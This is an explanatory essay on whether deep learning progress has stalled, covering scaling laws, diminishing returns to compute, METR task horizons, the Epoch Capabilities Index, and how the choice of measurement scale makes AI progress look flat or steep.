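# Has deep learning progress stalled? Diminishing returns, ground-breaking discoveries and noise

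## The claim that deep learning has stalled, and the terms needed to judge it

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence by training neural networks with many layers, adjusting the numbers inside them to reduce error on data. Nearly all of today's chatbots, image generators and coding assistants use it. It moved to the centre of AI research after 2012, when the network AlexNet won a well-known image-labelling contest by a wide margin. People have questioned for years how long the progress can last. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* traces the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall" to the critic Gary Marcus in March 2022, and similar announcements have followed.

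One version of the claim that deep learning has stalled is that ground-breaking discoveries are made as often as ever, but performance has changed from decade to decade by no more than the chance variation in results. Judging this claim requires some knowledge of how developers train deep learning systems and how researchers score them.

### Training

A neural network is a stack of layers, each with many simple units that pass numbers to the next layer. Every connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and training means changing these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image model whose early layers detect edges and simple shapes while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The model learns these features during training rather than having them programmed in.

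A language model starts training with random weights. Greene (2026) describes the training loop in *Compression and Intelligence*. The model takes a sequence from the training data and assigns a probability to each next symbol based on the preceding symbols. A formula then turns those probabilities into a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted what actually came next, and the training algorithm changes the weights to raise the probability the model gives the true sequence. Each change is small, and the model becomes accurate by repeating the loop over many training examples, as many as trillions according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

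All this takes compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Google's Jeff Dean recalls that as a student in 1990 he hoped using 64 processors instead of one would let neural networks solve more interesting tasks. The networks turned out to need about a million times the computing power available then.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, they run the loop above on a vast body of text and code. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, an automatic check or a human rater scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

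### Scoring

The simplest score for a pretrained model is its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of unseen text or code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the words to be predicted. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum before averaging, a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so a lower loss is better. Researchers also call this average the log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to that number, so a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, the same as a guess between two equally likely words.

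OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published these figures for the company's own models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had held out of training.

Loss covers only pretraining and, as Kaplan points out, does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later training stages and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Someone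 looking only at loss would have thought progress had stalled in those years. The same post mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into pieces, so the early comparison is slightly uncertain. Cotra and Denain find that since early 2026 loss has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Most public comparisons instead use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score and compare systems. One example is the ImageNet competition, which asked teams to write programs that label images. In 2010 and 2011, every team got at least 25% of the images wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. In 2012, AlexNet got 16.4% wrong. A baseline is the older or simpler method against which researchers compare a new one, and here the baseline is the older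 programs.

Good baselines take a lot of work. In AIhub's *Are deep learning's returns diminishing?* (2021), a discussion among four researchers, Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University said that to show a promising new algorithm beats earlier ones, a PhD student has to run a huge number of experiments to find the right settings for the network. This makes it tempting to tune the new method carefully and leave the old one on its default settings, but anyone who does so will probably report an improvement even if the new method is no better.

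### The argument

No single author seems to have made the stall argument in full. Its pieces come from several people, and together they run like this:

1. Premise 1: ground-breaking discoveries in deep learning arrive about as often as before.
2. Premise 2: between one decade and the next, performance has changed no more than noise.
3. Conclusion: each discovery now yields less, so the capabilities of AI systems will grow slowly.

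A ground-breaking discovery is a new method or finding that changes what later developers build on. Noise is the variation in measured results that would occur even if no method had improved.

Many researchers would accept premise 1. Ten years after AlexNet, Geoffrey Hinton, one of its three creators, told VentureBeat that the rapid progress in AI would continue to accelerate. Dean, reviewing the years 2011 to 2021, saw remarkable progress and a surge of research, with more than 32 times as many machine-learning preprints in 2018 as in 2009. Neither remark settles the matter, because Hinton was making a forecast and a count of papers mostly reflects the number of people writing them. The AI researcher François Chollet makes this objection to paper counts in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*.

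Premise 2 is about deep learning as a whole, but the evidence usually offered for it covers only some fields. JPT's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real*, a reprint of a news article from *Science*, reports the view of Davis Blalock, then a graduate student at MIT, that some of the gains in AI may not exist. Blalock and his colleagues compared 81 methods of pruning, which trims a network so that it runs more efficiently, and found no clear improvement over ten years. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* quotes the *Science* article as saying that "core progress in AI has stalled in some fields", with information retrieval and product recommendation as examples.

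The claim is also ambiguous. It could mean that systems perform no better than they did a decade earlier, or that they improved no more in the latest decade than in the previous one. The argument needs the first meaning, because equal gains each decade are steady progress. The two meanings are easy to confuse when progress is described as "flat". In the same interview, Chollet describes work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of major scientific discoveries. Significance per unit of time was flat across physics, biology and medicine. Chollet rightly takes this as linear progress that consumes exponentially growing resources. He guesses that deep learning is similar, with less significance in each paper but many more papers.

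### Four ways for both premises to be true

The premises pull against each other, because a discovery that changes what developers build on ought to show up in what their systems can do. A little notation helps to find where the gains could go missing. Let *S* be true performance at the start of a decade, and let *g*₁ to *g*ₙ be the gains that the decade's *n* discoveries bring, each on top of everything before it. Researchers see performance only on some scale *f*, and with some measurement error *e*. The change they measure is

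*f*(*S* + *g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ) − *f*(*S*) + *e*

Under Premise 1, *n* is as large as before, and under Premise 2, the whole expression is no larger than *e* usually is. Provided nothing else lowered performance in the meantime, the premises can both be true only if one of four explanations, or a mixture of them, holds. Discoveries may have become much smaller (the *g*'s are tiny), the scale may hide the gains (*f* is nearly flat where systems now score), noise may hide the gains (*e* is large enough to swamp a real difference), or people may be counting the wrong things as discoveries (the *n* items on the list).

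*The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) argues that the impact of discoveries declines over time in science generally. Its toy model gives a new field 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random effort requirement between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give the most total impact within that limit. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher collected 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. This decline depends on the stock of discoveries being fixed. Chollet grants that real fields keep opening up new discoveries, but he thinks those openings lose impact in the same way. If the impact of discoveries has declined, recent ones should show smaller gains than older ones did when researchers test each against a well-tuned version of the method it replaced.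 That difference should appear on every reasonable scale and persist however often they repeat the test.

Progress in image recognition shows how a scale can hide gains. Sarah Constantin wrote in *performance trends in ai* (January 2017) that improvements in image recognition seemed to be flattening out as systems approached or passed human accuracy. About three weeks later, in *more on progress in image recognition* (2017), she plotted the negative logarithm of the error rate for six benchmarks. All showed a rising trend, with the possible exception of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A fall in error from 2% to 1% is as large as a fall from 20% to 10% on the logarithmic scale, but only a tenth as large on a plain accuracy scale. If the scale causes the flat stretch, it should disappear when researchers plot the same results on another defensible scale or move to harder tasks.

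Noise can hide progress on any scale. Suppose a score changes by two points when a team retrains the same network from different random weights. Ten discoveries worth a fifth of a point each would add up to two points over a decade, and a comparison of single runs could not separate that gain from luck. This could happen even if the discoveries were as large as those of earlier decades. If noise is the explanation, a steady gain should appear once researchers average over many runs and use larger test sets.

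People may also be listing the wrong discoveries. AlexNet would be on everyone's list, but Andrej Karpathy argues in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* that its architecture and training algorithm would have been "extremely recognizable" to Yann LeCun, who was already training neural networks in 1989. Karpathy gives most of the credit for the leap to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and cheaper, and to the people who built the tools for collecting and labelling images. AI Impacts finds that AlexNet's result did not amount to a jump of more than ten years' progress at the previous rate, though that rate is a rough estimate from two years of earlier competition data. Pachocki suggests that the many techniques in current systems mostly harness one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If people count the wrong things, the dates of celebrated discoveries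 should be a poor guide to when performance rises, and any gains should come mostly from compute, data and small improvements that nobody lists.

The conclusion that each discovery now yields less follows only if discoveries have shrunk. If the scale is bad or the measurements are noisy, actual performance has gone up. If the list is bad, the count in premise 1 is weak evidence of whether real discoveries are many or few. The last step, from smaller discoveries to slow growth in capabilities, also assumes that more compute and data will not make up the difference.

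### Diminishing, slowing, stopped

People who argue about whether deep learning has stalled often confuse three claims: that returns to an input diminish, that progress slows over time, and that progress has stopped. Returns to compute diminish when each additional unit improves performance less than the one before, regardless of how much time passes. Progress slows when performance rises less per year than it used to, regardless of how much developers spend. Progress has stopped, or stalled, when the yearly gain, measured on a scale the speaker has named, falls to near zero and stays there.

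AlexNet took five to six days to train on two graphics processors. By 2018, NASNet-A had halved AlexNet's error rate but used more than 1,000 times as much computing, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article by Neil Thompson and three co-authors, quoted in Mind Matters (2021). Returns to compute had diminished, following what the article describes as a steep power law. Progress had not stopped, since the error rate halved in six years, but two results are not enough to tell whether it slowed during that time.

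The panel at AIhub was discussing that same article. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University said that simply adding more computation was "definitely hitting diminishing returns". Stephen Hanson of Rutgers replied that it was far too early to predict an AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapse. They could both be right, because Dietterich was talking about how much each added unit of compute improves performance and Hanson about what would happen in the coming years. One could check Dietterich's claim by plotting performance against compute, and Hanson's by plotting it against time.

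## What diminishing returns are, and why they need not slow progress

The marginal return to an input is the extra performance that one more unit of it brings. In deep learning, the input is usually compute. Researchers have repeatedly found that error falls as compute increases, following a curve called a power law, and the shape of that curve determines how diminishing returns affect the speed of progress.

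### Error and compute

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, write the law for language models as

*L* = *A* × *C*⁻ᵅ + *L*₀

*L* is the pretraining loss, *C* is the number of calculations in the training run, and *A* and *α* are constants that researchers fit to data. *L*₀ is the irreducible floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly from the words before it. More compute can lower only the rest, called the reducible loss. The values *A* = 1070, *α* = 0.155 and *L*₀ = 1.7 come from earlier fits, known as the Chinchilla scaling laws.

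With these values, a model trained with 10²¹ calculations has a reducible loss of about 0.59. Ten times the compute lowers it to 0.42, and another tenfold increase lowers it to 0.29. Each tenfold increase removes 30% of the remaining reducible loss. The second increase uses ten times as much additional compute as the first but lowers the loss by less, so each added unit of compute reduces the loss by only about a fourteenth as much.

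If reducible error falls as compute to the power of −0.1, for example, halving it takes 2¹⁰ times the compute, or about 1,000 times. Going from 10% to 5% therefore takes about 1,000 times the compute, and reaching 2.5% takes about a million times the starting amount. These returns diminish sharply, but if compute grows fourfold a year, it grows about a thousandfold every five years, so the error halves every five years. If compute only doubles each year, each halving takes ten years.

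In general, when compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time to halve the reducible error is

ln 2 / (*α* × ln *g*) years

This formula does not include the amount of compute already in use. Progress slows if *g* falls or if the power law stops holding, but diminishing returns are present throughout and do not slow it by themselves. "Steady" here means that the error falls by the same percentage each year. In percentage points, the gains shrink from 5 in the first halving to 2.5 in the second.

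Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Developers can put a larger share of their chips into one training run for a while, but training compute cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever.

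Better algorithms help too. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it has the same effect as extra compute. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that it multiplies effective compute by 2.8 each year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the figure at around six. Taking the lower estimate together with 4.3-fold growth in actual compute gives about 12-fold growth a year. The time to halve the reducible error then works out as follows:

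| Yearly growth in effective compute | Exponent 0.1 | Exponent 0.155 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10 years | 6.5 years |
| 2.5-fold | 7.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 4.3-fold | 4.8 years | 3.1 years |
| 12-fold | 2.8 years | 1.8 years |

Broader measures of capability have also risen steadily. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score based on its results on many benchmarks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that scores of this kind rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. If compute grows exponentially, the index should rise by equal amounts each year. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Compute doesn't explain all of this rise, since models without reasoning training gained only 6 points a year.

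### The forecast that compute would become too expensive

Steady progress of this kind requires exponentially growing inputs, and somebody has to pay for them. A year before their article comparing AlexNet with NASNet-A, Thompson, Greenewald and two colleagues published a much longer analysis, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). It examined 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation and named-entity recognition (finding names of people, places and organisations in text). Many of these papers gave few details about compute, so the team used two measures: the number of calculations in a single pass through the network, and the "hardware burden", which is the number of processors multiplied by their speed and by the training time.

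On ImageNet, using the first measure, error fell as compute to the power of −0.11. Equivalently, compute rose with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took around 500 times as much compute. The estimate was loose, with a 95% confidence interval from the 7th power to nearly the 14th, or about 130 to 15,000 times the compute. Differences in compute explained only 43% of the variation in performance. When measured by hardware burden, the relationship was steeper, at about the 14th power for ImageNet and around the 50th for object detection, translation and named-entity recognition.

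In theory, deep learning could need far less compute. Thompson and colleagues consider networks that have more weights than training examples. In these networks, the number of weights has to grow with the number of examples. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so it grows with the square of the data. Error falls at best with the square root of the data, so halving it should take four times the data and 16 times the compute. Thompson and colleagues took the gap between this figure and the 500 times seen in practice as a sign that large improvements might be possible.

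Up to 2019, developers had mostly increased compute by using more machines for longer. NoisyStudent, a 2019 image model, trained for about as long as AlexNet, but on about 1,000 of Google's specialised chips instead of two graphics processors. Compute in leading systems had grown about tenfold a year since 2012, much faster than chips were improving, so the cost of training was rising almost as fast as the compute.

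Thompson and colleagues started from an ImageNet error rate of 11.5%. They projected that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times more compute and cost about $100 billion, and that reaching 1% would cost about 10²⁰ dollars. They did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They concluded that compute would soon limit progress in many applications, and that developers would have to find much more efficient methods or see performance stagnate.

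These projections depend heavily on the exponent. Cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% means dividing it by 2.3, which takes about 100,000 times the compute if compute scales with the 14th power, but only about 1,800 times if it scales with the 9th. The team also tried an exponential curve, which fitted the data about equally well, but with that curve reaching 5% would cost 10¹⁹ dollars instead of 10¹¹. Since the choice of curve changes the estimate by eight orders of magnitude, we can't learn much from the extrapolation about where the limit is.

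Developers have kept paying for more compute since 2020. In Our World in Data's estimates, the model that used the most training compute is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. That is nearly 10,000 times the figure Thompson and colleagues listed for the ImageNet results of their day, and about a tenth of what they thought the 5% target would need. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, though it covers all the company's computing and not a single training run. Thompson and colleagues were right that progress would demand far more compute, but they expected the money to run out much sooner than it has. Fogelson and colleagues point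 out that such growth can last only while revenue keeps up with it, as it has so far.

Algorithms have also improved. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of algorithmic progress were worth a tenfold increase in compute, or about 2.2-fold a year, which is less than either of the more recent estimates. The estimates are for different kinds of model, so the difference is not good evidence that algorithmic progress has sped up. Thompson and colleagues also warned that finding better algorithms may itself take more compute. If so, a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too, and the two cannot simply be multiplied as in the table.

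### Small gains over many steps

The power law describes error on single predictions or short questions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that small improvements there can add up to large ones on long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ, and the length of task it can complete with a success rate of *s* is

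*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that is 99% accurate on each step completes half of all 69-step tasks, and at 99.5% it completes half of all 138-step tasks. That half-point gain would be hard to notice on a benchmark of short questions, yet it doubles the length of task the model can handle. The next doubling takes only a quarter of a point, and the one after that an eighth. On a graph of accuracy per step, progress would seem to be ending even while task length kept doubling.

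Fogelson and colleagues combine this with the power law. When errors are rare, the task length at which half of attempts succeed is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. If compute grows exponentially and the error rate falls as a power of compute, task length grows exponentially.

Task length has grown exponentially, but faster than this reasoning suggests. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon for 50% success was doubling every 207 days. With the Chinchilla exponent, halving the error takes about 90 times the compute, so halving it every 207 days would need effective compute to grow more than 2,000-fold a year, compared with the 12-fold growth estimated above. Either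 accuracy per step improved for other reasons, with reinforcement learning the obvious candidate, or the formula for task length is incomplete.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success whatever happened before, and that models never correct their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had gone wrong in more than half of its attempts. Larger models stayed correct for more turns than smaller ones. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

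To find out why, the team inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse a model did on turn 100, and making models larger did not fix this. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected. They could also complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, reached 432.

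Reasoning models do not satisfy the assumption either. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, on chains of arithmetic with either 24 or 48 steps. Each short chain was the first half of a long one. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the short chains but only 573 of 800 on the long ones. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. The actual success rate was about 50 percentage points lower in this experiment and 13 points lower in a similar one with another model. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to account for much of the loss of accuracy.

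METR's software tasks at first seemed to fit the simple formula quite well. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Since 0.8³ is about 0.5, the horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the horizon for 50% success. METR found that it was between a quarter and a sixth. In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found a declining failure rate for every model. A declining rate would mean that agents do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than the simple formula predicts.

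Zhao proves that the METR curves cannot show whether the failure rate declines within each task. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Success on long tasks comes mostly from the easier ones, so the overall failure rate seems to decline even if the rate within each task is constant or rising. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote to the earlier paper.

Models can also recover from mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats *p*ⁿ as only a baseline, because recovery can raise the success rate above it and errors that depend on one another can shift the rate in either direction. It cites a study of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents often failed to recover from their first mistake. In the paper's own simple model, success on long tasks depends mainly on how often agents detect and repair errors. Better recovery would therefore let agents complete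 longer tasks even if accuracy per step stayed the same.

The exact doubling rule is therefore unreliable, but the growth in task length does not depend on it. METR measured that growth directly and found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, about as fast as the 50% horizon. Ord reports that the shape of the failure curve changed little as models improved, while the failure rate fell at all task lengths. But nobody really knows how long a task these agents can do with 99% success, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give answers that differ by a factor of 20.

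### Large and small developers

Gundlach and colleagues use the power law to argue that developers with little money will catch up with richer ones. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows about 4-fold a year for the first and 14-fold for the second. The gap in loss widens at first, peaks after a little over three years and then closes as both losses approach the floor. With an older, smaller estimate of the power law's exponent, the gap peaks after about ten years.

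Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, the best models in a fixed price range came much closer to the best models overall. When they compared models by number of weights instead, the gap appeared constant or growing. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) sets out conditions under which competition and diminishing returns together let weaker developers catch up. The result requires that weaker developers still have ways to improve that the leaders have largely used up, and it doesn't hold when extra investment has little effect on the capability in question.

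The gap between large and small developers can narrow without the leaders slowing down. In the model of Gundlach and colleagues, the large developer's reducible loss falls by about a third every year and the small developer's by about a fifth. The absolute gap closes because both have less and less loss left to remove, but the ratio between their losses keeps growing. After ten years, the small developer has about seven times as much reducible loss as the large one.

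Fogelson and colleagues, including the three people who wrote the earlier paper, now say that whether small developers catch up depends on the measure. The gap eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as a test score, but it may never close on a measure without one, such as task length. They give the example of two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch, so the difference between large and small models will eventually hardly matter. The other wants the AI to work for as long as possible without help and will keep benefiting from the larger model.

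Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their conclusion applies to reinforcement learning, because it can teach models skills they would not acquire by imitating human text. Pretraining has continued to improve, and Kaplan shows that Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, has fallen over time. But capabilities also improve without any fall in loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with public weights and estimated how fast they would improve if pretraining loss stayed the same. At constant loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best scores among such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

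## How the choice of scale makes progress look flat or steep

Pretraining loss and benchmark indexes can disagree about how fast the same models are improving. Even a single set of results can look flat or steep, depending on the scale. Suppose three successive systems label images with 90%, 99% and 99.9% accuracy. The first improvement is 9 percentage points and the second only 0.9, so on a chart of accuracy progress seems to be ending. But each improvement cut the share of wrong labels tenfold, from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%. Other scales give other pictures of the same three systems:

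| Scale | First system | Second system | Third system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Negative logarithm (base 10) of the error rate | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right answers for each wrong one | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Chance of 100 right answers in a row, if errors are independent | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |

The gains shrink on the accuracy scale, stay equal on the logarithmic scale and grow on the other two. All four scales are valid. A company whose staff correct every wrong label saves 90,000 corrections per million images with the first improvement and 9,000 with the second, so for that company progress slowed. A company that needs batches of 100 images without a single mistake could not have used the first system, and gains more from the second improvement than from the first.

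In January 2017, Sarah Constantin claimed, based on a chart of ImageNet accuracy, that progress in image recognition was flattening out, and she suggested that the field might be getting close to the limits of deep learning. She added a note withdrawing the claim after someone pointed out that gains in percentage points have to shrink as accuracy nears 100%. ImageNet results improved roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016 when measured by the negative logarithm of the error rate, apart from a jump in 2012.

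Some flat stretches remain after a change of scale, though. For MNIST's handwritten digits, Constantin gives error rates of 0.7% to 0.8% for the best methods of 1998. The record fell to 0.4% within five years, 0.39% within ten, 0.23% within 15 and 0.21% within roughly 20. The first halving took about five years, and the second was still not quite complete about 15 years later, so progress slowed to around a third of its earlier rate even on the logarithmic scale. This is better evidence of a real slowdown than a flat accuracy curve, but the differences are tiny. The test set has 10,000 images, so the last improvement, from 0.23% to 0.21%, amounts to two images.

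Translation was a harder case because two measures of quality gave different results. Constantin looked at BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. Google's 2016 neural system scored 0.404 from English to French and 0.263 from English to German, while one company's systems had scored between 0.25 and 0.45 in 2012. She could not tell whether neural networks had improved BLEU scores at all. But human raters judged the neural translations 60% to 87% better.

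### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured, so going from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 °C to 30 °C. But the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. A ratio scale, such as length in metres, has a true zero, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank.

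Saying that one system is better than another requires only an ordinal scale. Saying that progress has slowed requires an interval scale, because it means comparing the sizes of two gains. Saying that one system is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale.

Suppose the best systems of four successive years score 10, 20, 25 and 27 on some test. The gains are 10, 5 and 2, which looks like a slowdown. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 would serve just as well, and the slowdown would disappear. Scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8 would show an acceleration, though any scores that keep the same order would still show a gain every year.

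Researchers can therefore test Premise 2 of the stall argument without an agreed unit of capability, by running old and new systems on the same tasks many times and checking whether the new ones win more often than expected by chance. They do need such a unit to compare one decade's gains with another's.

### How the main measures get their units

A raw benchmark score counts the tasks a model gets right from a list that somebody chose. If 50 of a test's 200 questions depend on the same trick, a model that learns the trick gains 25 percentage points, and the next model may gain almost nothing. In *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) compares benchmarks to school exams. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but we wouldn't call them 50% better.

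Elo ratings, which come from chess, have a firmer basis. The probability that player A beats player B is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S*ᴮ − *S*ᴬ)/400))

where *S*ᴬ and *S*ᴮ are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, wherever on the scale the players are. Each equal step in rating multiplies the odds by the same amount, so a straight line on an Elo chart is an exponential curve on a chart of odds. For a competition, winning is more or less the whole point. But a model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 coding contests is not therefore a thousand times better at writing software. Even in chess the scale has limits, as Lewis points out. The best chess programs would draw endlessly from the normal starting position, so organisers have to start their games from unbalanced positions to find out which is stronger.

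The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies similar mathematics to benchmarks. It borrows from item response theory, a method psychologists use to score tests. The model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = *σ*(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), with *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates models. The link function *σ* converts the difference between capability and difficulty into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI uses the S-shaped logistic curve for *σ*. With *α* = 1, a model scores 27% if its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, and 73%, 88% or 95% if its capability is one, two or three units above.

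Epoch AI finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit a table of scores with many gaps. It says this makes it possible to compare models that nobody tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them. Epoch AI can choose any zero point and unit size for the scale. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index built on nearly 40 benchmarks and scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 with medium reasoning scores 150. Before that rescaling, GPT-5's score was 2.7.

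Free choices of that kind do no harm to an interval scale, but the link function matters more. It makes a rise from 50% to 73% count as the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%. Other S-shaped curves could fit the data about as well and would space the models differently, though Lewis thinks this would change only details. The assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, whether it tests chess puzzles or programming, is more doubtful. If each benchmark can have a curve of its own shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

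METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit, minutes of human work. METR timed skilled people on 170 tasks lasting from a few seconds to eight hours and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length, *t*. It then gave the tasks to models and fitted a curve for each one:

chance of success = *σ*(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

The horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is the ECI formula with log *h* as the capability and log *t* as the difficulty.

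Minutes have a true zero, but the number of minutes a task takes depends on who does it. On maintenance tasks from METR's own codebase, METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the outsiders it timed, so a task that took the outsiders two hours took the engineers about 12 minutes. If everyone METR timed had worked twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

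The same results can look exponential or linear, depending on the measure. Lewis found that the horizon grows exponentially, while the share of METR's tasks that models complete rises roughly linearly, by about 6 percentage points per doubling of the horizon. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, Claude Opus 4.5 one of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to minutes, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all the progress before it. Measured in doublings, that step was 1.3, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

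Lewis suspects that counting doublings is closer to how people think about ability. The time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, so a steady rise in skill would produce exponentially longer horizons. But employers pay for time, which is a reason to look at the exponential curve instead, and we can't tell from the data which view is right.

The unit of pretraining loss comes from mathematics alone, once researchers have fixed the test text and the way the model splits it into pieces. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next piece of text rises from 40% to 47%. The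 gain looks modest for one piece, but it compounds, so a passage of 100 pieces becomes more than three million times as probable. Neither number measures what the model can do for a mathematician. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### The argument that capability has no good axis

Lewis concludes from this that no existing measure is an interval scale of AI capability, so nobody can say how fast capability as such is growing. A score has to reflect what the test measures, and what the test measures has to reflect what people care about. Loose connections are usually enough to preserve order, but both must be very tight to preserve the size of gains. In Lewis's example, a football player's running speed has an exact unit, and faster players tend to be better, but running 10% faster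 does not make a player exactly 10% better at football.

Benchmarks also change along with the models. Their makers usually choose tasks that the best current models get partly right, because a test that every model passes or fails cannot separate them. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks came to cover narrower ranges of difficulty, scores on those benchmarks could keep rising at the old pace. The ECI can correct for this with its estimates of *D* and *α*, but the correction relies on the assumption that every curve has the same shape.

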